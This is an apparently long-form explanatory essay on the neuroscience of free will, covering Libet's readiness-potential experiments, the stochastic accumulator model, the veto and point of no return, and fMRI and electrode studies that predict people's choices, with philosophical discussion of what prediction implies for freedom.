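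However, the computer also combined the signals from the same electrodes into a pattern. This pattern began to differ between intended and unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand moved, about half a second before the intention the man reported. He also placed his movements and the tones that followed them about half a second too early on the clock. If he misjudged his intentions by the same amount, even the average firing began well before he was aware of intending anything. He had been paralysed for eight years and was an expert user of the device, so his sense of timing may be unusual.

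In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex of two people paralysed in all four limbs. This region, towards the back of the brain, helps to plan movements. One participant had used her implant to play a virtual piano and remarked that "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it." The computer had apparently picked up her plans before she felt that she was acting on them.

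In the main experiment, a cue told participants whether to shrug a shoulder or try to squeeze a hand, and they chose when to do it. Brain activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before W, the reported time of the urge to move, and the rise was visible in single trials. The same pattern of activity had first appeared right after the cue, long before the urge, which complicates the support that the later rise alone would give Libet.

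To find out where the activity before W came from, the researchers let one participant choose before each cue whether to take part in that trial. She took part in about two-thirds of the trials. When she had opted out, the cue produced the activity only briefly or not at all. Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the activity carries out the participant's earlier choice to perform the task. This is direct evidence for Mele's point about the agreement to move, although it comes from one person.

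The researchers found no sign of the participant's choice to take part until the cue appeared, probably because this part of the brain does not handle such choices. A sceptic could still argue that unconscious activity elsewhere in the brain came before that choice. Libet investigated the same question for wrist movements, but this experiment could not answer it for the choice to take part.

The timing of the activity matched the movement better than it matched W, so these neurons seem to prepare movements without producing awareness of them. Richard Andersen, who took part in the study, suggests in Caltech's *New insights into the neuroscience behind conscious awareness of choice* that a neighbouring area may monitor the planned movement and generate the awareness. Electrical stimulation of that area gives people an urge to move. People with damage to the parietal cortex can still start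 movements, but they report the urge at about the moment they move, rather than the usual 200 milliseconds or so before. On this view, W depends partly on a monitoring process, and a late W need not mean the intention began late.

### The veto and the point of no return

Libet and colleagues thought that even if the brain starts a movement unconsciously, the person might consciously stop it. W, the reported time of the urge to move, came 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, and they argued that this left time for a veto. As evidence, they noted that students sometimes felt an urge, held back and waited for another one. But they had recordings only from completed movements, so they could not show that a readiness potential had come before the urges that students let pass.

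Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can stop a movement once the readiness potential has begun. Participants could press a button with one foot whenever they liked while a light was green, but had to hold still if it turned red. A computer monitored their EEG and turned the light red when it predicted a press. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, people could cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If the signal came after this point of no return, they moved anyway.

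The result counts against the strongest version of step 2, in which the start of the readiness potential makes the movement inevitable. It counts less against a weaker version, in which the brain has already decided by then, because people can decide to move and then change their minds.

This point of no return is also a problem for Libet's veto. If people become aware of the urge 150 milliseconds before the movement but can no longer stop it in the last 200 milliseconds, they become aware too late to stop. But participants in the 2016 experiment needed time to see the red light and react to it, and someone who stops herself may not need as long. Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at only 130 milliseconds before the movement. It probably also varies from one movement to the next, and W is too uncertain to show whether people have any time left to stop. *Force monitoring reveals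 single trial dynamics of motor control* found that participants who moved on cue could sometimes halt a movement that had already begun to change the force of their hand on a sensor.

Even if a person has enough time to stop a movement, the decision to stop may begin unconsciously, as Libet thought the decision to move does. The red light does not settle this, because it came from outside the person. Shum and colleagues describe a model in which brain activity builds up to one threshold, where the person becomes aware of intending to move, and then to a later point of no return. If the activity falls back between the two, the movement does not happen. The fall could come from the person's reasons for holding back, but it could also be chance, in which case calling it a veto would overstate the person's control.

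A veto would also preserve only some of the control that responsibility seems to require. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* points out that doing the right thing sometimes means acting, not just suppressing an urge. For example, a man who sees a child fall into a pond has to pull her out, and the power to veto an urge would not help him do it.

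## What the readiness potential measures

Step 2 of the argument from Libet's experiment depends on the early-decision account. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu, Roskies and colleagues, 2021) contrasts that account with the late-decision account, on which the brain commits to moving only in the last tenths of a second before the movement.

Suppose a man leaves a party at eleven. He may have decided to go at half past ten and spent the next half-hour finding his coat and saying goodbye. Or he may have felt restless on and off all evening and got up when the feeling was strong. Either way, someone looking back from eleven would find signs that he was about to leave, but he had decided beforehand only in the first case.

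Schurger, Hu and colleagues favour the late-decision account, though they say the question is still open. The early-decision account has to explain why the brain would wait for a varying time, sometimes a second or more, between deciding to flick a wrist and flicking it. It also has to explain why programs that monitor the readiness potential predict movements poorly in real time, and why the nerve pathway from the motor cortex to the muscles suddenly becomes more excitable only about a tenth of a second before the muscles contract. The late-decision account fits all of this, as well as the late times that people report for W. But it needs another explanation for the slow rise in the signal, because on this account the rise happens before the brain has decided to move.

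### A running total with noise

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) offered such an explanation. It adapted the stochastic accumulator, which psychologists had long used to model judgements about what people see. In these models, a driver who sees a shape in the fog gathers evidence that it is a car and brakes when the total reaches a threshold. Libet's participants had no evidence to gather, because no moment was a better time to move than any other. The 2012 model replaces evidence with a weak, constant pressure to get on with the task, and random fluctuations make the total reach the threshold sooner on some trials than on others.

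At each small step of time, the total changes according to this equation:

dx = (I − kx)dt + cξ√dt

- *x* is the running total, which starts each trial at zero.
- *dt* is the length of the step, a thousandth of a second in the simulations, and *dx* is the change in the total during that step.
- *I* is the constant push towards moving. It represents the demands of the task, since participants know that they should not wait for ever.
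- *k* is the leak. The total loses a fixed share of itself at each step, so older input counts for less and less.
- *ξ* is random noise, a fresh number at each step from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- *c* sets the size of the noise. The square root of *dt* is there because random steps partly cancel out, so a hundred of them typically add up to only ten times the size of one.

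When *x* reaches the threshold, the brain commits to moving, and the participant presses the button about 150 milliseconds later. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene compare this commitment to tipping over the first in a row of dominoes. The rest will normally fall, but someone quick enough could still pull one out.

The values that best fitted their participants' behaviour were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298, with *c* set at 0.1. Without noise, the total would rise until the leak cancelled the push, which happens when kx = I. It would level off at I/k = 0.22 and never reach the threshold. It would get 63 percent of the way to 0.22 in two seconds and 92 percent in five.

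With noise, the total wanders around 0.22. In each step, the noise adds c²dt to the variance, and the leak removes 2k dt times the existing variance. The two balance when the variance is c²/(2k), or 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is 0.078 above the average level, or about 0.8 standard deviations, so the total is never far from setting off a movement. If the threshold were twice as high, it would be nearly four standard deviations above the average, and the participant would hardly ever move.

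### A ramp that nothing started

Once the total has settled into fluctuating around 0.22, it sometimes reaches a high value, a distance *h* above 0.22. The noise is then as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so only the push and the leak affect its average path. Averaged over all such moments, the total's distance above 0.22 is *h*e^(−kt) after *t* seconds.

The same is true in the other direction. A record of this kind of wandering has the same statistical properties whether one reads it forwards or backwards, so the average value *t* seconds before the chosen moment was:

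I/k + he^(−kt)

With k = 0.5, the average was 61 percent of its final height one second before, 37 percent two seconds before and 14 percent four seconds before. On a graph, this is a ramp that rises imperceptibly at first and then more steeply. But nothing began at any point along it. The total was going up and down as usual each time, and the ramp appears only because the chosen moments were all high ones. Similarly, the days before a city's hottest days are warmer than usual on average because warm weather tends to last, but nothing happened on those days to determine when the hottest days would come.

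Time-locked averaging selects moments in much the same way, because it lines up recordings at movements, and in the model movements occur when the total is high. Since the first threshold crossing ends the trial, the average excludes every case in which the total was already above the threshold a moment earlier. This makes the curve somewhat lower before the crossing and steeper just before it. The total's initial climb from zero also lowers the early part of the curve. The percentages above therefore indicate what kind of curve to expect, but finding its exact shape requires a simulation.

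Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene ran that simulation. They chose the push, leak and threshold to match how long their participants waited before pressing a button, without using the brain recordings. They then lined up the simulated runs at the moment each reached the threshold, averaged them, and turned the resulting curve upside down because the scalp signal is negative. This curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the readiness potential recorded from 14 participants between three seconds and 150 milliseconds before the press.

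If the readiness potential is a curve of this kind, it has no real starting point. A researcher who measures its onset is then measuring when it becomes large enough to notice, and comparing that time with W cannot show whether the brain decided before the person did. Schurger, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments have found a straighter ramp, for which a starting point would make more sense, and that nobody knows what determines the shape.

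The model could also explain why crayfish show a similar build-up one or two seconds before they start walking. Slow fluctuations are common in all kinds of nervous systems, so a crayfish could produce the build-up without anything like a human plan.

### Catching the brain near the threshold

The model led to a new prediction. If the total wanders all the time, an unexpected signal to move will sometimes arrive when the total is already close to the threshold, and the response should then be fast. To test this, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene had participants repeat Libet's task, but told them to press the button at once if they heard a click. For each of 13 people, they compared the fastest third of these responses with the slowest third. In the half-second before the click, the scalp signal was more negative for the fast responses than for the slow ones.

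The click came at a random time, so nobody could have been preparing for it. Participants might have been about to move anyway, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when this happened. They excluded those trials, about 4 percent of the total. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial, so a general build-up of readiness does not explain the result.

This shows that activity like the readiness potential can occur when no self-initiated movement is about to happen. It does not show that chance fluctuations produce the readiness potential before the movements people do initiate, and Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene say their study does not prove this.

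### What averaging leaves out

Time-locked averaging shows what happens before movements, but not how often the same activity occurs without a movement following. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, compare this to looking back at people's weight from the day they start a diet. On average, they will have gained weight beforehand. But many people gain weight without going on a diet, and those who do diet had not yet decided to when they started gaining weight.

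Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose a researcher divides a long recording into 1,000 short windows, one in ten of which ends in a movement. Ramps fill 95 percent of the windows that end in movement and half of those that do not:

| | Ramp | No ramp | All windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement follows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No movement follows | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 545 | 455 | 1,000 |

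A researcher who looks only at the movements finds a ramp before nearly all of them. But only 95 of the 545 ramps, or 17 percent, are followed by a movement, so anyone who predicted a movement after every ramp would be wrong about five times out of six. The ramp still helps predict movement, since a movement follows only 5 of the 455 windows without one. If the real figures were like these, it would be odd for each ramp to be the result of a decision to move, because people surely don't change their minds five times out of six.

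Real figures are hard to get because the noise in an EEG recording is about ten times as large as the readiness potential. Schurger, Hu and colleagues describe a study that used the average readiness potential as a template to search recordings for similar shapes. The search found some, but they point out that any such template will match some of the noise.

### Slides that advance by themselves

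Jeay-Bizot and colleagues therefore recorded periods that ended in a movement and similar periods that did not. Their 15 participants watched a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each photograph, a word told them whether the slide was "manual" or "automatic". They advanced manual slides by pressing a button whenever they liked, once about three seconds had passed. The computer advanced automatic slides after delays drawn from the same person's viewing times on manual slides, so participants could expect a new picture after about the same time in either case. Each participant saw between 350 and 1,400 slides.

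The researchers then trained a program to tell manual slides from automatic ones using half a second of EEG at a time. They scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen manual slide as more likely to be manual than a randomly chosen automatic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed close to 0.5 until about 100 milliseconds before the button press and reached 0.87 just after it.

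The average signal before a press showed the usual slow build-up, which began much earlier. The exact times depend on how one defines a beginning, and the researchers used three definitions:

| Definition of the beginning | Build-up in the average signal | Rise in the program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Last point at the baseline level | 1,130 ms before | 440 ms before |
| Point after which 90 percent of the total effect occurs | 770 ms before | 340 ms before |
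| First statistically reliable difference | 530 ms before | 100 ms before |

By every definition, the build-up starts well before the program can use it. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues attribute the earliest rise in the score partly to a few unusual participants. Three other people did a version closer to Libet's, in which they waited for an urge to move and, on automatic trials, let it pass. Their results were much the same.

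Earlier studies that reported much earlier predictions had usually trained a program to tell the moments before a movement from moments a few seconds earlier in the same trial. When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues did this with their own recordings, the program appeared to succeed one to two seconds sooner. It also appeared to succeed with simulated noise that contained no movements. A slowly fluctuating signal tends to move further from its earlier values over time, so a program can tell late moments from early ones without detecting anything about a coming movement.

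eLife published the study in its original, unrevised version, together with the comments of its reviewers. One reviewer objected that failing to find an early difference in 15 people does not show that there is none. The program's scores were slightly above chance before the last 100 milliseconds, and the average signals for the two kinds of slide seem to separate about half a second before the press. The program could clearly detect the large difference at the moment of the press, but an earlier difference would probably be smaller. The reviewer also suspected that the processing had left avoidable electrical noise in the data.

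This serious objection also makes the result weaker support for the accumulator. If a wandering total sets off the button press, it should on average be closer to the threshold half a second before a press than half a second before an automatic slide change, so the program would have a difference to detect. EEG may be too noisy to reveal such a small difference on single trials, but the same noise could also hide an early decision. The simulations cannot settle this. When the researchers tested the matched comparison on simulated data, they drew the "manual" and "automatic" trials from the same source, so the program could only guess.

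The same reviewer noted that a score plotted at 100 milliseconds before the press uses EEG from as early as 600 milliseconds before it. Early activity might therefore have contributed to the program's success. But the program did little better than guessing when it used windows that ended earlier, even though they contained much of the same activity. So the last few tenths of a second must have added something important.

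The other reviewer objected that the two kinds of slide differ in whether the person moves, so the experiment is about movement, not intention. This limits what the experiment can show about awareness. But the early-decision account is a claim about when the brain commits to moving, and comparing trials with and without movement is a reasonable way to test that claim.

The study makes it hard to treat the EEG build-up as a sign of a decision, because the build-up seems to reveal so little about whether a movement is coming. It does not rule out an early decision that EEG cannot pick up, and Jeay-Bizot and colleagues say one might be visible in individual neurons.

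Time-locking also seems to explain why earlier studies found that the size of the readiness potential varied with the phase of the breath. In *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (2026), Jeay-Bizot, Schurger and others re-examined the original data and a new set of recordings. The link disappeared when they grouped trials by the phase of the breath at the moment of movement. People tend to move at particular points in the breath, and the readiness potential is largest near the movement, so it appears to vary with breathing even in simulated data where the two are unconnected.

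### Rival explanations

Another late-decision account explains the readiness potential by slow waves in the cortex's electrical activity rather than by an accumulator. Each wave lasts more than ten seconds, and the waves occur whether or not anyone is about to move. In 2016 Schmidt and colleagues suggested that people are slightly more likely to move while this activity is becoming more negative, because the motor system is then easier to excite. Averaging the recordings that precede many movements would therefore produce a downward slope. Gavenas and colleagues point out that the waves continue throughout the experiment, whereas the accumulator restarts with each trial. The two ideas are compatible, since the waves could supply the accumulator's noise.

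A model with no noise during the trial poses a more serious challenge to the late-decision account. In this model, the linear ballistic accumulator, a total starts at a random level and rises in a straight line at a rate also set at random when the trial begins. The time at which it will reach the threshold and trigger the movement is therefore fixed from the outset. If the threshold is 6,000, a total that starts at 3,000 and rises by 1 at each step will reach it after 3,000 steps. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, found that this model also produces realistic waiting times and a good match to the readiness potential. It also predicts faster responses to clicks when the signal is more negative, because the total is then closer to the threshold.

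Bogler and colleagues do not claim that this model is right, only that the existing evidence leaves both possible, because nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that the other model relies on. They also question the support from animal research. In one experiment, rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Schurger, Hu and colleagues note that a noisy accumulator reproduced the rising activity in a motor area before the rats gave up. But most of the activity that predicted how long a rat would wait occurred around the start of the trial or before it, which is easier to explain if something settles the waiting time early.

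The experiment in which Gavenas and colleagues interrupted people with a tone offers a way to choose between the models. Only a noisy accumulator model fitted their results, with people's answers depending on what the total did just after the tone. The signal before the tone did not differ according to people's answers. It should have differed if the total rises in a straight line, because a steep rise after the tone would then mean a steep rise before it. It should also have differed if the readiness potential begins with an unconscious decision and people report whether that decision has occurred.

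This result supports the noisy accumulator, but it assumes that people's answers depend on the accumulator's total. When Gavenas and colleagues assigned the answers at random, as if they were unrelated to the readiness potential, every model fitted equally well. Their recordings suggest that the answers may in fact be unrelated to it, because another signal, a brain rhythm over the motor cortex, was weaker before the tone when people said they had been preparing.

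The traditional view is that the readiness potential reflects preparation for a particular movement. A January 2026 study, *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, provides some support for this view. Twenty-eight people bent an elbow whenever they liked, against different loads and at different speeds. The signal was larger before movements against heavier loads and smaller before slower movements. It therefore seems to carry information about the coming movement, which random fluctuations alone would not explain. But a signal can depend on the movement a person has in mind without showing that she has decided to make it now. The accumulator model also leaves out the last 150 milliseconds before a button press, when the brain is already carrying out the movement.

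*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the signal varied from trial to trial. Participants waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead when they chose, and in others the researchers told them when to skip. The recordings became more alike before self-initiated skips, which suggests that a consistent process led up to them. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the researchers assumed that the noise decreases before a self-initiated movement.

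Schurger, Hu and colleagues reply that a change before a movement, whether in the average or in the variability, need not be intentional preparation. That is true, but the extra assumption makes the accumulator model less attractive, since part of its appeal was that nothing special had to happen before a movement until the total reached the threshold. If something regularly reduces the noise first, the model has to include a cause for that reduction, and preparation is an obvious candidate.

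### How much the noise contributes

Bogler and colleagues show that the constant push supplies most of the accumulator's input, so the common description of noise as driving the movement is misleading. In a single step of a thousandth of a second, the noise is typically almost thirty times as large as the push. But the noise goes both ways and largely cancels out, while the push always goes the same way. After one second, the push has added 0.11 and the noise has typically added or removed about 0.1. After nine seconds, those amounts are 0.99 and about 0.3.

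In 10,000 simulated trials, the push had added an average of 0.7 by the time the total reached the threshold, and the noise had added nothing on average. The leak accounts for the difference between 0.7 and the threshold. On long trials, the noise mostly reduced the total. In 52.7 percent of the simulated trials, the total crossed the threshold within the first five seconds, while the average was still climbing. This differs from Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene's description of the brain as moving closer to the threshold and then waiting for a random crossing.

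Only the noise in the model differs from one trial to the next. It therefore explains why a participant waits four seconds on one occasion and twelve on another, though it contributes little to her moving at all.

### Is noise any better than an unconscious decision?

If the accumulator model is right, Libet's participants did not make an unconscious decision half a second before acting, and noise determined when they moved. That may not reassure someone who was worried by the idea of an unconscious decision. Such a decision might at least reflect what a person wants, but a random fluctuation does not, and it is hard to see why a movement it sets off should count as the person's own.

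Schurger, Hu and colleagues think the answer depends on what freedom requires. Some libertarians believe that the agent herself must cause a free act without anything causing her to do so, and they will not accept noise as a substitute. Libertarians who require only that the act be undetermined may like the model if the noise involves real chance, which brain recordings cannot show. They would still face the old objection that chance gives a person no control. Compatibilists don't need chance, but some may object that the noise, not the person, settled when she moved.

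One reply is that the person was content to leave the moment to chance. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene give the example of someone who reads a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. She intends to drink it but has no reason to care whether she reaches for it now or half a second later, so if a fluctuation determines the timing, she loses no control that she wanted. Libet's participants were in a similar position once they had agreed to move.

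*The performance of mind* goes further and treats the build-up as part of carrying out that earlier conscious decision, as neurons in several regions gradually become active until they reach the threshold. The push's large contribution fits this view well, because the push represents the demands of a task that the participant accepted. The noise matters even less in a later version of the model. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) replaced the original noise with noise that fluctuates slowly, as brain activity does. Bogler and colleagues calculate that the push alone would then raise the total to 0.167, well above the threshold of 0.1256. The participant would therefore move even without noise, and the noise would affect only when she moved.

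A sceptic can answer that the push is just a number chosen to make the simulated waiting times match the real ones. Bogler and colleagues suggest that it might represent the gradual build-up of an intention, but nobody has found the push in the brain or shown that it comes from a conscious decision.

Leaving a decision to chance is also acceptable only when the outcome does not matter. A man who broke a promise because of a random fluctuation could hardly say that he had been content to leave the choice to chance. The model does not imply that this happens, because a good reason could act as a much stronger push. If the constant term *I* were 1 instead of 0.11 and everything else stayed the same, the total would reach the threshold after about a third of a second, and noise would typically change that time by less than a tenth of a second. Schurger, Hu and colleagues consider it a strength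 that the model covers both random and reasoned decisions. Bogler and colleagues are more cautious, because the constant term represents evidence in reasoned decisions but only the demand to move in random ones.

In some versions of the model, something the person does helps determine when she moves. Schurger, Hu and colleagues suggest that a participant might mentally rehearse the movement from time to time and move when a rehearsal coincides with a fluctuation in the right direction. But this version also predicts a slow build-up in the average signal, so the readiness potential alone cannot show whether it is true.

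## Predicting which option a person will choose

Libet's students chose when to move, but the movement was always the same. Brain activity that predicts which of two options a person will pick would be harder to dismiss as general readiness, because someone can be ready to move without favouring either one. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues reported such activity several seconds before people said they had decided (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*).

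### Left or right, adding or subtracting

Participants lay in an fMRI scanner and watched a letter that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they chose one of two buttons, one under each index finger, and pressed it at once. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average they took about 22 seconds to press, and by their reports, they made 89 percent of their decisions in the last second before the press.

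The researchers looked at fine patterns of activity within small spheres of brain tissue. For each sphere, they trained a program on nine of a participant's ten sessions to tell the patterns before left presses from those before right presses, and then tested it on the tenth. The frontal and parietal areas whose patterns predicted the choice did not become more active overall before a decision.

The program could predict the choice from activity in two regions, the frontopolar cortex at the very front of the brain and an area of parietal cortex near the midline, towards the back. Its accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could make these predictions from activity seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons, the researchers estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds. Mistakes of a few tenths of a second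 in reporting the decision could not explain a lead this long.

*The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) also describes a 2013 experiment in which participants chose between adding and subtracting instead of between finger movements. The screen showed a new letter and a new digit every second. When participants felt the urge to add or subtract, they noted the letter and did the calculation on the next two digits. The possible answers then appeared in random positions, so participants could not have prepared a particular finger movement beforehand. Among the 17 people whose data the researchers used, activity in the frontopolar cortex predicted the choice up to four seconds ahead with 59.5 percent accuracy, and activity in a similar parietal area did so with 59 percent.

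In the Max Planck Society's *Unconscious decisions in the brain* (2008), John-Dylan Haynes, the neuroscientist who led the research, said that the 2008 findings call into question the assumption that the conscious mind makes our decisions. He was more cautious in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2008), saying that his group did not yet know where in the brain the final decision was made, or whether people could still reverse a decision that these brain regions had prepared. Practical Ethics' *Who’s this ‘we’, Dr Soon?* (2008) raises the question of who "we" are when scientists ask whether we choose freely. An early signal looks much more threatening to free will if a person is only her conscious self than if she is the whole of her brain, body and mind.

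In a control experiment, the researchers told participants when to choose a hand, so that they chose consciously at a known moment. The frontopolar cortex carried information about the choice at that moment too, so the early signal may be less different from conscious choice than it seems. Soon suggests that the two options may compete outside awareness until one wins and becomes conscious. If so, a weak early signal might mean only that one option was slightly ahead.

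### Single neurons and mice

Electrodes inside the brain have produced higher accuracy, but mostly in detecting that a person is about to decide to move, rather than in predicting which option they will choose. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from 1,019 neurons and small clusters of neurons while 12 people with epilepsy did Libet's task. Using 256 of these from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, a program detected an approaching decision to move with more than 80 percent accuracy 700 milliseconds before W, the reported time of the urge to move.

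The researchers pooled recordings of the 256 neurons from different patients as if they came from one brain. With 37 neurons recorded together in one session, the program was 73 percent accurate half a second before W. It compared activity shortly before W with activity a second or two earlier in the same trials, so the study lacked a proper control condition without movement. Only three further patients chose between their left and right hands, and the program identified the chosen hand well above chance, but from a small sample of neurons.

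In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared brain activity before a movement with activity in randomly chosen periods. Six mice could pull a lever for water whenever they liked, while a camera recorded activity across the surface of the cortex. A program could predict a pull three to five seconds ahead. But a mouse often pulls several times in a row, and activity left over from one pull can help to predict the next. When the researchers used only pulls that followed at least 15 seconds without one, the average lead time for each mouse fell to between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds. Filtering out fast fluctuations in the signal raised it to between three and seven seconds. The study is good evidence that a mouse's brain activity changes well before it acts, but it doesn't show that this activity can predict which option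 a mouse will choose, because the mice were not choosing between two levers.

### What 60 percent amounts to

If people choose each of two options half the time, a program that guesses will be right about 50 times in a hundred. One with 60 percent accuracy will be right ten more times. Information theory gives another way to measure this. The uncertainty about a two-way choice, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

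where *p* is the probability of one of the options. A balanced choice has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If a program is right with probability *p* whichever option the person chooses, its prediction removes 1 − H(p) of that bit:

| Accuracy | Extra correct predictions per hundred | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.03 |
| 68% | 18 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 30 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 40 | 0.53 |
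| 100% | 50 | 1.00 |

When a person chooses between two equally likely options, a method that predicts the choice with 80 percent accuracy gives nearly ten times as much information as one with 60 percent accuracy, although it adds only three times as many correct predictions to what guessing would achieve. At 60 percent accuracy, about 97 percent of the uncertainty about the choice remains.

Even this may exaggerate how well the scanner predicted a particular button press. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, point out that the published accuracies measure how well the program sorted combined recordings, not single choices. Each session contained only about ten choices, and the researchers combined the recordings before all the left presses in a session into one pattern and those before all the right presses into another.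 Combining recordings reduces noise, so the program would probably have done worse with one press at a time.

### Could the program have been reading the last choice?

People who try to choose at random tend to switch between options too often. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska asked whether this habit could explain the results from Haynes's group. If a participant's brain still held a trace of her last button press, a program could detect the trace and do better than chance by predicting the other button.

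Allefeld and colleagues found that 11 of the 12 participants in the button experiment switched options more often than they repeated them. A simple rule based only on the previous choice predicted the next one with 64 percent accuracy in that experiment and 62 percent in the arithmetic one. At 64 percent accuracy, the rule provides about 0.06 bits of information per choice, roughly twice as much as a prediction with 60 percent accuracy. The rule appears to predict choices at least as well as the scanner data did, although the comparison is imperfect because the rule predicted single choices and the scanner results came from combined patterns.

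This does not show that the program was using the last choice. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues reply in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014) that a trace of the last press would have to be extremely clear for the program to reach 60 percent accuracy this way. Suppose the trace reveals the last press with probability *q*, and the last press predicts the next with probability 0.64. A program that relied on the trace would then predict the next press correctly with probability 0.64*q* + 0.36(1 − *q*). The second term is there because the program is also right when it misreads the last press and the last press would have predicted the wrong button. To reach 60 percent, *q* would have to be about 0.86. Soon reports that even the motor cortex, around the time of a press, revealed which button the participant had pressed with less than 80 percent accuracy.

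The group also tested the idea directly by training the program to identify the previous choice from the same brain activity. If the activity were a leftover trace of that choice, the program should have done better at this than at predicting the next choice. It did significantly worse, and no better than chance. A trace should also fade with time, but the program's predictions of the next choice had become more accurate as more time passed since the previous press.

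Together these results make it unlikely that the early activity is a simple trace of the previous choice, but it could still reflect a leaning that earlier choices helped to create. A participant who had pressed left twice might begin to favour the right, partly because of those presses and partly for other reasons. Activity that reflected this leaning could predict her next press slightly better than chance while revealing very little about the last one. Haynes's group accepts that one choice must influence the next somehow, since choices do not come out of nowhere. The dispute is therefore about what the early activity represents. If it reflects only a leaning, it does not show that the participant had already decided.

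### Classifying is not the same as forecasting

Another objection applies even if earlier choices have no influence. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, imagine a man who paces between two walls, taking each step left or right with equal probability. Each wall has a lamp and a button that he presses whenever he gets there. The power is nearly always off and comes on only for an instant at random times, so he presses the buttons many times before a lamp lights. He will probably have crossed the room many times by then, so his current position gives no clue as to which lamp will light next.

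Rusconi and Valleriani simulated this walk, cut out the steps before each flash and aligned them to the flash. They then trained the same type of program that Soon and colleagues used. It classified walks as "left" or "right" with accuracy well above chance several steps before the flash, even though nobody watching the man could have forecast which lamp would light.

The program succeeded because the researchers had, in effect, told it when the flash would come. The simulated man could move only one step at a time, so he had to be near the left wall shortly before the left lamp lit. When the researchers let him jump anywhere in the room in a single step, the program's accuracy stayed at 50 percent. Slowly changing signals, such as those from fMRI, are therefore the most likely to create a false impression of forecasting.

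The program in the button experiment had similar help. It worked with activity from a known number of seconds before a decision, but someone watching the scanner live would not know that a decision was seven seconds away. If a lamp is going to light in three steps, the man's position indicates which one, and the early brain activity could likewise indicate which button the person will press. But it would be wrong to conclude that the brain had started on a course towards the left button seven seconds earlier, just as the man was not heading for the left lamp.

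Researchers can get around this problem by fixing the moment of choice in advance. *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*, by Maoz, Ye and colleagues, describes an experiment that did this with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. After a five-second countdown, the patient and an experimenter each had to raise a hand. The patient won ten cents if they raised different hands and lost ten cents if they raised the same one, so she had a reason to be unpredictable. In the live version, a program learned from the first 70 percent of the trials and predicted the patient's choice in the rest. Half a second before the countdown ended, the experimenter heard a tone through an earphone that indicated which hand he should raise to win.

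The predictions were right 68 percent of the time in the two patients who played this version. The researchers later ran an improved program on stored recordings from seven patients. Its predictions were right about 65 percent of the time at more than four seconds before the signal to move, and 83 percent of the time close to the signal.

The live predictions came before the patient moved, early enough for an opponent to use them, but she may already have decided by then. Nobody asked the patients when they had made up their minds, and a patient who had consciously chosen a hand early in the countdown would have been easier to predict.

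### If the predictions were perfect

All these human results are more than ten years old, and better electrodes and programs may well improve on them. A defence of freedom that depended on accuracy being only 60 percent would weaken as predictions improved, so it is worth asking what would follow if a machine predicted every choice correctly.

Being able to predict a person's choice would not show that the person was forced to make it. Suppose Nadia's car breaks down at midnight and she phones her friend Ruth, certain that Ruth will come because she has never left a friend stranded. Ruth does come, but Nadia's certainty did not make her. Now suppose a robber points a gun at Ruth and is just as certain that she will hand over her keys. Ruth is equally predictable in both cases, but she is forced only in the second, by the gun rather than by the robber's certainty.

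A perfect scanner could also work in either of two ways. It might detect Ruth's concern for her friends, or it might detect something that would send her out to the car whatever she thought about it, which would be a case of bypassing. The scanner would be equally accurate either way, so its accuracy alone could not show which of the two it was detecting.

Nadia gets better at predicting Ruth's choices as she gets to know her, but Ruth does not seem to become any less free. This is a difficult case for Aaronson, who doubts that people could be free if a machine predicted all their choices.

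An incompatibilist can answer that the example works only because everyone assumes Ruth could have stayed in bed. Nadia is very confident, but there could still be a small chance that Ruth will refuse. A machine that could not be wrong would seem to leave no such chance.

The same worry arises about a God who knows in advance what everyone will do. One traditional reply is that God's knowledge depends on the choice, not the other way round. If Ted is going to fetch a beer, God knows that. If Ted were going to stay on the sofa, God would have known that instead. Someone who sees Ted walking to the fridge knows that he is walking but does not make him walk. On this view, God somehow sees the future as people see the present.

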